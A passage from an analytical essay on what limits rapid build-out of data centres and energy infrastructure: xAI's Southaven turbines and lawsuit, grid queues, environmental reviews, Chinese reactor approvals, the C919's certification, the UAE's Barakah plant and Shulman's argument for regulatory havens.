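xAI has a reasonable defence for the first few months, since it asked the regulator and got a favourable answer. The defence is weaker after January, because the fleet more than doubled once the EPA had stated its position. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. It also hadn't ruled on the NAACP's request for an order to stop the pollution in the meantime, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

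### Government support and small fines

In June 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened "American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026)). Mississippi's governor wrote to the court in support, and a Pentagon official said xAI's model, Grok, was one of only four advanced commercial models that could support national security work. Judge Brown refused the department's request on 19 October, according to Jones's *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (2026).

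The Memphis dispute is mixed evidence for the argument that governments under pressure will loosen approval requirements. The executive branch couldn't remove the legal requirement, because Congress had given citizens the right to sue over it. But the turbines kept running during the lawsuit, so it had not delayed xAI.

The possible fines are also small compared with the value of the power. The law allows up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At the lower figure, the first 495 megawatts at Southaven would be worth about $13.6 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 1% of that. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fine could reach $3.4 million a day, or a quarter of the revenue. (Revenue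 isn't profit, and chips are expensive, so a fine that large would hurt.)

An order to switch the turbines off would be a much stronger deterrent. In July 2026 xAI agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). By then xAI will have used them for most of its wait for the permanent plant and grid power.

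The regulator has been stricter about construction. In October it sought about $6.1 million in penalties because xAI had started earthworks at three sites before its stormwater permits covered them (ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*). The penalties would equal less than half a day's revenue from 495 megawatts at Cleanview's lower estimate.

### Waiting for the grid

To connect a new power station to the US grid, the developer files a request, and the grid operator simulates how the extra power would affect its lines. If the lines need upgrading, the operator works out who should pay, the developer signs an agreement, and the utility does the work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median time from request to operation was about five years for plants that opened in 2023, up from less than two years for those that opened in 2008.

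Speculative requests cause much of the delay. By the end of 2023, developers had built only about a fifth of the projects that joined the queue between 2000 and 2018. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo its calculations for the others. Most US operators now study requests in groups and ask for larger deposits, which should discourage developers who only want to hold a place.

These figures are for power stations. Data centres normally apply to their local utility because they use power instead of supplying it, and no equally good national figure exists for how long they wait. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, connecting a 100-megawatt site can take about seven years, according to an International Energy Agency estimate in TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines*.

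Texas used to be known for quick grid connections. By late 2025, large customers there had asked for more than 200 gigawatts, though the grid had never supplied more than about 85 at once. In August 2026 the state paused grid approvals for data centres, exempting some projects. The rest could get no approval at all, which is worse than a long queue. Developers can still buy chips and put up buildings during the pause, so it probably makes generating power on site more attractive.

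### Federal environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before they make them, and these reviews get much of the blame for slow construction in the United States. The most detailed kind, an environmental impact statement, took a median of 3.5 years for statements finished between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and the median had fallen to about 2.2 years by 2024. Agencies write these statements for fewer than 1% of the decisions the act covers. Most of the others fall under categorical exclusions, which let classes of routine projects skip detailed study.

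The reviews have recently become easier to finish and harder to challenge:

- A 2023 law set a two-year limit for impact statements. Since July 2025, applicants can pay 125% of the cost and get a one-year limit.
- In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about what a review must cover. The case concerned an 88-mile railway for carrying crude oil in Utah. The court held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.
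- A July 2025 executive order told agencies to use existing exclusions, and create new ones, for large data centres and their power supplies. The Energy Department's February 2026 exclusion for advanced reactors belongs to the same push.

None of these changes would have helped xAI in Southaven. Its air permit came from a state regulator under the Clean Air Act, and a private data centre on private land often needs no decision that triggers a federal review. The *Seven County* ruling also does not affect lawsuits over missing air permits.

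The changes matter more for the infrastructure around a data centre, such as transmission lines across federal land. SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years in planning and permitting before construction began in 2023. Utilities can't connect customers who depend on a new line until it is built, so some of the time developers spend waiting for a grid connection is spent waiting for another company's site permit.

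### Generating power on site

Many other companies are now building their own power supplies. OpenAI chose gas turbines for its first Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 2025. The site's developer, Crusoe, ordered another 13 generators in April 2026 from ProEnergy, a Missouri company that rebuilds old jet engines to produce electricity. xAI has installed eight rebuilt engines at Southaven, each able to generate up to 50 megawatts. An analyst quoted by TechRadar says developers who use such machines can have a data centre running in 24 months.

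The largest plan is for Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas. SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, wants about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells there for a $24 billion data centre, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bloom Energy Booms On SpaceX’s $24 Billion Data Center Plans* (2026). Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They pollute less than turbines, but SpaceX still applied to the Texas environmental regulator for a permit. It would need environmental approval instead of grid approval, and environmental approval is usually faster.

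Equipment becomes scarce when many buyers try to avoid the grid at once. Bloom Energy, which makes the fuel cells, already has about $20 billion in unfilled orders. The Vanguard USA cites a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years, which is as long as the typical wait for a grid connection. Small turbines and old jet engines are attractive partly because buyers can get them sooner, though they usually waste more fuel than a large modern plant.

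### What the neighbours pay

The Southaven plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, but independent reporting supports complaints about noise. Gaffney visited a family whose children said the turbines kept them awake, and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle them. The family's mortgage is about $500 a month, and the mother doesn't think they could afford to move.

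The harm to health is harder to measure. If the NAACP's estimate is right and the first 27 turbines ran constantly, they would emit about 0.8 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, several times as much as a modern gas plant with catalytic controls. Nicholas Mailloux, who studies air quality at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said emissions from roughly half the later plant would be comparable to those of the country's 25 highest-emitting gas plants (International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*). But these are estimates of what the turbines could emit. The city of Memphis tested the air near the first data centre in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. Critics pointed out that it hadn't measured ozone, the area's main air pollution problem.

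Connecting a data centre to the grid can also raise costs for the utility's other customers. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that in Louisiana, the utility Entergy has backed away from a promise that its customers wouldn't help pay for the power supply to a huge Meta data centre. On-site generation can spare customers some of that cost, but it moves the pollution and noise closer to people's homes.

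Harress also reports that voters across the country overwhelmingly rejected data-centre projects and initiatives in the November 2026 elections. Developers who build before they have permission may therefore save months on one project but make the next harder to approve. Building early hasn't yet hurt xAI much, since it announced two more data centres in Southaven the week before the vote.

### Which limit comes first

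| Possible limit | Typical wait | How developers avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Product certification | None for chips or gas turbines | No need |
| State or county air permit | About six months in Memphis | Claim that the turbines are temporary |
| Federal impact statement | Two to three and a half years | Choose a site that needs no federal decision |
| Grid connection | About five years for power stations; up to seven for a data centre in Northern Virginia | Generate power on site |
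| Large gas turbines | More than five years for some models | Use smaller turbines, old jet engines or fuel cells |

The grid connection is usually the first limit on data centres in the United States today. Equipment supply comes second, because it determines how many developers can generate their own power. Air permits come third, because they take months while the other two take years. Waiting for them would have delayed each xAI project by only five to seven months. Tesla's factories also lost little time to permits, though mostly because Germany let the company build before the final decision. A site permit could still be the first limit where local voters want no data centre at all.

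The order could change in an industrial explosion. Robots could build turbines, transformers and power lines much faster, and AI could run grid studies in hours. That would shorten the two longest waits, so permits would make up more of the remaining delay. Approval capacity would be less of a problem than it is for reactors, because dozens of state and local agencies issue air permits. Doubling the US electricity supply would take about 400 plants the size of the permanent one at Southaven, or eight per state. State agencies could probably handle eight each for a year or two, but not 16 each the year after and 32 the year after that.

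Air permits also limit pollution itself, and faster paperwork can't change those limits. A new plant can't push the local air over federal limits, and where the air is already too dirty, its owner generally has to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere before building. Each new gas plant leaves less room under the limits for the next one nearby. If a growth loop ran on gas, companies would have to clean up the exhaust, build in emptier places or switch to solar and nuclear power, unless Congress relaxed the limits.

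## Reactors and airliners in China, and the case for regulatory havens

China approves about ten nuclear reactors a year and finishes standard ones in five to six years. Its new designs have taken much longer. A gas-cooled reactor in Shandong took 11 years from first concrete to commercial operation. The C919 airliner took 14 years from launch to a Chinese type certificate and still has no European one. These cases test the reply that heavily regulated work would move to a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by permitting what others delay or forbid. China's government has got approved hardware built in large numbers, but it hasn't got new hardware approved any faster than other governments have.

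### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, makes the case for regulatory havens in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He grants that rules can stop construction, as in New York and San Francisco, where legal limits on building have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built whole cities very quickly, and he expects governments to become more accommodating as the payoff grows.

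Shulman's main example of a potential regulatory haven is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has used favourable rules to attract industries other than oil. If automated industry could raise incomes to $1 million or $10 million per person and the United States refused to allow the construction, he thinks the UAE would allow it, because it could multiply its income by 100. Other countries would see the gains they were missing and might also fear falling behind militarily, which he considers the most powerful motive. He adds that cheap AI lawyers would help companies with the paperwork, and that AI advisers could help politicians and voters adapt.

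Nuclear power is an apparent counterexample, but Shulman argues that the incentives to adopt it were weak. He agrees that strict rules made it uncompetitive in most countries even though a few welcomed it, and he thinks this was a mistake because pollution from fossil fuels kills far more people. France gets a very large share of its electricity from reactors, but it couldn't deliver that electricity to the whole world, and the power wasn't cheap enough to ship everywhere as hydrogen or liquid fuel. A few willing countries could therefore capture only a small part of the possible benefit. Having too few civilian reactors also didn't cause any country to lose the Cold War. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, offered a large military advantage, and every great power built them or relied on an ally that had them.

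Shulman thinks automated industry would bring both that kind of military advantage and much larger economic gains. The industry could start in one region and spread to trading partners, the oceans and eventually space.

His point about electricity needs a qualification, because countries can export power indirectly by selling goods made with it. Iceland does this by using cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power to make aluminium. A haven could likewise run its factories on reactors that nobody else would license, then sell robots and machine tools, which most countries let in without a product certificate. This makes his argument stronger for the future, but it also means geography alone can't explain why nuclear havens never developed. Nuclear electricity wasn't cheap enough to attract the world's heavy industry.

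### How large a haven has to be

A small haven would take several years to affect world growth much. The UAE produces about 0.5% of world output. If its economy doubled every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, world growth would reach the 30% threshold after six or seven years, and the UAE would produce half of the world's output after eight. If China, which produces about a sixth of world output, grew that fast instead, world growth would reach the threshold after one year, and China would produce half of the world's output after about two and a half.

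The UAE might also run short of land. It uses roughly 20 gigawatts of electricity on average. If power use rose in step with output, a hundredfold increase would require solar farms on about 80% of the country, judging by the output of an existing plant near Abu Dhabi. A tenfold increase would require about 8%, so the first three doublings would fit easily. After that, the UAE would need other sources of power or land in other countries.

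### Ten reactors a year

China doesn't have these problems of size, and its government has wanted more nuclear power for decades. The State Council, the country's cabinet, decides which reactors may go ahead.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors approved | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

The figures up to 2024 come from World Nuclear News' *China approves 11 new reactors*, and the last two from its *Ten new reactors approved in China* and *China approves construction of eight more reactors*. Lin's (2026) *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* reports a total of 49 since 2022, which agrees with these figures. Each of the latest eight will cost about $3 billion.

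Most of the new reactors share one design, the Hualong One, which produces about 1,200 megawatts. Ten were operating in China and abroad by the summer of 2026, and another 37 had approval.

After the State Council approves a reactor, builders prepare the site while they wait for a separate permit to build the reactor itself, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The State Council approved Haiyang 5, in Shandong, in April 2025. Work on its nuclear island, which contains the reactor, began 18 months later, going by the start date in Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction*. The NRC now also has 18 months to decide on a new reactor in the United States, although some of the Chinese interval was presumably site work.

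| Reactor | Type | First concrete | Latest milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changjiang 3 | Hualong One | March 2021 | Commercial operation, September 2026 | 5 years 6 months |
| Tianwan 7 | Standard Russian design | May 2021 | Grid connection, October 2026 | 5 years 5 months |
| HTR-PM | First of its kind | December 2012 | Commercial operation, December 2023 | 11 years |
| Linglong One | First of its kind | July 2021 | Tests before fuel loading, October 2026 | 5 years 3 months so far |

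The dates for the two standard reactors come from World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026) and Global Times' *Tianwan nuclear power plant Unit 7 in China-Russia cooperation project* (2026). Building the same design repeatedly hasn't made construction much faster. The first Hualong One, at Fuqing, took five years and nine months, only three months longer than Changjiang 3, though the pandemic may have slowed both.

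China's main advantage is that it can build dozens of reactors at once. Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* attributes this to the capacity of Chinese suppliers and top-down strategic direction. In 2026 China's nuclear capacity passed France's, as IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* (2026) reports.

China's nuclear expansion is still slow by the standards of an industrial explosion. China has 64 operating reactors and 56 under construction or approved, according to Global Times. If it finishes all of them by about 2033, its nuclear capacity will have grown by around 10% a year. Industry forecasts of 200 gigawatts by 2040 and 400 by 2060 imply slower growth after that. Ten new Hualong One reactors add only about 1% to the country's electricity supply.

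Ten approvals a year is also not far above the six plants a year that the NRC could handle, by a rough estimate. The Chinese number probably reflects a cautious political choice more than a limit on how many applications officials can process, even though the government badly wants output. The government froze approvals after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and approved no conventional reactors from 2016 to 2018. Its 2014 energy plan confirmed the 2012 target of 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, but the country had only about 51 that year. The same plan called for studies of inland plants, yet all 49 reactors approved since 2022 are on the coast.

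Solar power, which needs no nuclear licence, grew much faster. China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. Even allowing for nights and cloudy days, those panels should produce about three times as much electricity as the 11 reactors approved that year.

### Two designs that took much longer

The HTR-PM is a 200-megawatt, helium-cooled reactor that holds its fuel in balls the size of tennis balls. It grew out of a small test reactor that Tsinghua University began building in 1995 and first ran in 2000. The government made a full-scale demonstration a national science priority in 2006, but the freeze after Fukushima delayed the start of construction until December 2012. The builders expected to finish in about five years, but they had to make large components that no one had produced before, and the plant didn't enter commercial operation until December 2023.

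Eight months later the State Council approved a larger successor, the Chilong-1, and two Hualong Ones at the same meeting, all for Xuwei in Jiangsu. Work on the first Hualong One began in January 2026, but the first concrete for the Chilong-1 wasn't poured until around November, judging by Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy hạt nhân lai đầu tiên thế giới*.

Construction of the three generations of gas-cooled reactor began in 1995, 2012 and 2026, about 17 and 14 years apart. The timing of the last approval suggests that officials wanted to see the demonstration plant working before they allowed the next one. This kind of delay recurs with every generation.

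Linglong One, a 125-megawatt reactor cooled by ordinary water, is a less radical design. China National Nuclear Corporation started developing it in 2010 and completed a preliminary design in 2014. The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed its safety in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of Chinese SMR under way* (2026). The agency doesn't license reactors, though some reports call its review an approval. Construction was due to start in 2017, but the American Nuclear Society says the project hit "regulatory snags" and didn't break ground until 2021. That four-year delay, probably due in part to the general pause in approvals, was longer than the 23 months TerraPower waited for its construction permit in Wyoming.

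The later schedule slipped too. *New nuclear technology sees vast export potential* (Global Times, 2023) relayed a claim that the reactor would be ready by the end of 2025, almost five months ahead of the original 58-month plan, which would have ended in May 2026. In October 2026 the builders were still testing the plant without fuel and hoped to load fuel by the end of the year.

By then Linglong One had been under construction for almost as long as the neighbouring Hualong One took to build, although it will produce about a tenth as much power. UDN's *中國大陸年底前 將啟動全球首座陸上SMR並達成商轉* cites a report from the research centre Carnegie China, according to which Linglong One costs twice as much per unit of capacity to build as a large reactor. Later copies may well be cheaper.

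China is still ahead of the United States in building advanced reactors. It has one in commercial operation and a small one almost finished, while American companies have dozens of designs on paper and a few low-power test reactors. State funding and patience seem to have mattered more than quick approval, since the HTR-PM survived six years of delay that might well have bankrupted a private start-up.

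Tesla built its Shanghai factory so quickly partly because it, too, began with a settled design, a car it already made in California.

### The C919 at home and abroad

Comac, a state-owned company, launched the C919 in 2008 to compete with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. It planned to fly the aircraft in 2014 and deliver it in 2016. The C919 first flew in May 2017, Chinese regulators certified the design in September 2022, and the first paying passengers flew in May 2023.

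Comac's C919 took five years and four months to go from first flight to certification. The 737 MAX 10 took as long, after two fatal crashes had made the FAA stricter, and the Boeing 787 took a third of the time. Hostility from the Chinese government can't explain the wait, because it owned Comac and wanted a national success. Comac had certified only one jet before, and from 2020 new US export rules made some parts and technical help harder to obtain. Chinese regulators also had a reason to be thorough, because a certificate that foreign authorities considered lax would be worth little abroad.

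Most international airlines won't consider a new model unless the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has certified it, according to AviTrader (2025). Comac has largely avoided the American process and concentrated on EASA. It hoped to have the C919 approved in 2025, but that April EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said approval would take another three to six years (Jennings and Xu, *China’s C919 stuck on tarmac in Europe as certification timeline extended*). That would put approval between 2028 and 2031, roughly six to nine years after the Chinese certificate. In January 2026 the C919 was in the third of EASA's four stages, in which European pilots test how it behaves in stalls and other extreme conditions (Aviation A2Z (2026) describes the stages).

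ChinaTravelNews suspects that the timetable protects European industry. EASA oversees Comac's main European competitor, but there is little public evidence that it is delaying the review for that reason. Guillermet has praised the resources Comac is putting into certification and said he has no doubt it will succeed. He was also under little pressure to hurry, since no European airline had asked EASA to speed up the review in 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

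The home market has so far made up for most of the lost exports. China's three largest state-owned airlines have placed more than 300 firm orders, according to Air Data News. ChinaTravelNews cites a projection of 18 C919s for 2025, compared with 448 Boeing 737 MAXs and 654 aircraft from the A320neo family. At 18 a year, Comac would need about 17 years to fill those orders. European certification would therefore add few sales until Comac can build many more aircraft.

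Regulators in Indonesia, Vietnam and Laos also accept Chinese certification, according to AviTrader, and Comac has placed its older regional jet, the C909, with airlines in all three countries. If a haven's products were far better than anyone else's, more countries would probably accept them. The C919 gives them little reason to, since it is similar to aircraft Boeing and Airbus already sell.

China can't yet build the C919 entirely by itself. An American-French venture between GE Aerospace and Safran makes the engines, and China's own replacement engine is still in testing. In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the US government suspended licences to export engine technology to Comac, then restored them in early July. It could block these exports even though it had no say over whether the aircraft could fly in China.

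### Barakah and a borrowed approval

The UAE, Shulman's example of a haven, has already tried to build a nuclear industry quickly. In December 2009, three months after creating its nuclear regulator, it awarded a South Korean group a contract worth about $20 billion for four reactors at Barakah. The regulator's first director, William Travers, had been a senior official at the NRC.

South Korea had approved the design in 2002 and was already building two such reactors at Shin Kori, which became the reference plant for Barakah. The Emirati utility based its application on the safety analysis for Shin Kori. The new Emirati regulator drew on the Korean authorities' review instead of assessing the design from scratch, and checked differences such as the hotter seawater and blowing sand. The regulator received the application for the first two reactors in December 2010 and issued the construction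 licence in July 2012, just under 19 months later, which was a respectable time for an agency less than three years old. Builders poured the first concrete within days.

Opening the plant took longer. The first reactor was due to start in 2017. The builders declared it complete in March 2018, but the regulator didn't issue the operating licence until February 2020, and commercial operation began in April 2021. The operator needed time to train staff in a country where nobody had run a power reactor before. Problems at Shin Kori had also delayed the reference plant, which was supposed to provide operating experience for Barakah. So the finished reactor stood idle for about two years, even though the government wanted it running and another country had approved the design.

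All four reactors have been operating since September 2024, and they supply about a quarter of the UAE's electricity. Relying on another country's approval saved the regulator years of work on the design. Other small states could do the same with any hardware that a large country had already certified, but not with hardware that no competent regulator had examined.

### What a haven needs besides permission

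Many poor countries enforce few rules on construction and still attract little industry. A factory needs suppliers, reliable power, skilled workers and investors who trust the government not to seize it. Barakah had a Korean supply chain, thousands of foreign workers and a rich government to pay for it.

An industrial explosion would ease some of these shortages. Robots could do the work of welders and reactor operators, and AI could handle much of the engineering. Investors might readily fund a haven where a factory could pay for itself in a year. But the haven would have to import its first robots and chips, along with any ore it lacked. Until it could make everything itself, it would depend on trade, and its partners could tax its exports or refuse to certify them.

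Chips are the hardest part to replace. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus for AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had land, money and its own government's approval, but the chips needed American export licences. The US government didn't authorize sales to G42, the Emirati company behind the project, until November, and then only for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. China faces tighter limits. It has spent heavily on chip factories, but Dutch export controls prevent it from buying the most advanced circuit-printing machines, which only one company makes.

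In the same interview, Shulman cites chip export controls as a sign of how much governments already fear one another's progress in AI. These controls also weaken his example of the UAE, because a small state that depends on imported chips can become a haven only if the countries that control the chip supply agree.

### Agreement among great powers

Shulman concedes that great powers could slow growth if they agreed to. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asks whether people who had suddenly become rich might want a slower and safer transition. Shulman is somewhat sympathetic, and says that even enthusiasts for growth might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month. But each government would fear that others were going faster. If the great powers could limit that fear, he thinks they could slow growth significantly, though he doubts they would restrict it drastically.

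He gives no probability, but insists that sceptics have a lot to prove. A single country could hold back nuclear power or genetically modified crops within its borders, but holding back automated industry would require all the great powers to keep giving up enormous gains at the same time. Even his slower pace of one doubling a year would be explosive growth. An agreement that kept today's approval times for every power station would have to be much stricter than one that allowed that pace.

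Such an agreement might need fewer members than he implies, because the countries that control advanced chips could restrain small havens without their consent. The reply about offshore jurisdictions is therefore strongest when the willing jurisdiction is a great power. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill consider why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in physical industry, and whether such a state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

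China comes closest to that description today. It has the suppliers and the home market, and has shown that it can build dozens of approved reactors at once. It would still need enough advanced chips, and its government would have to approve far more than ten reactors a year or rely mainly on solar power.
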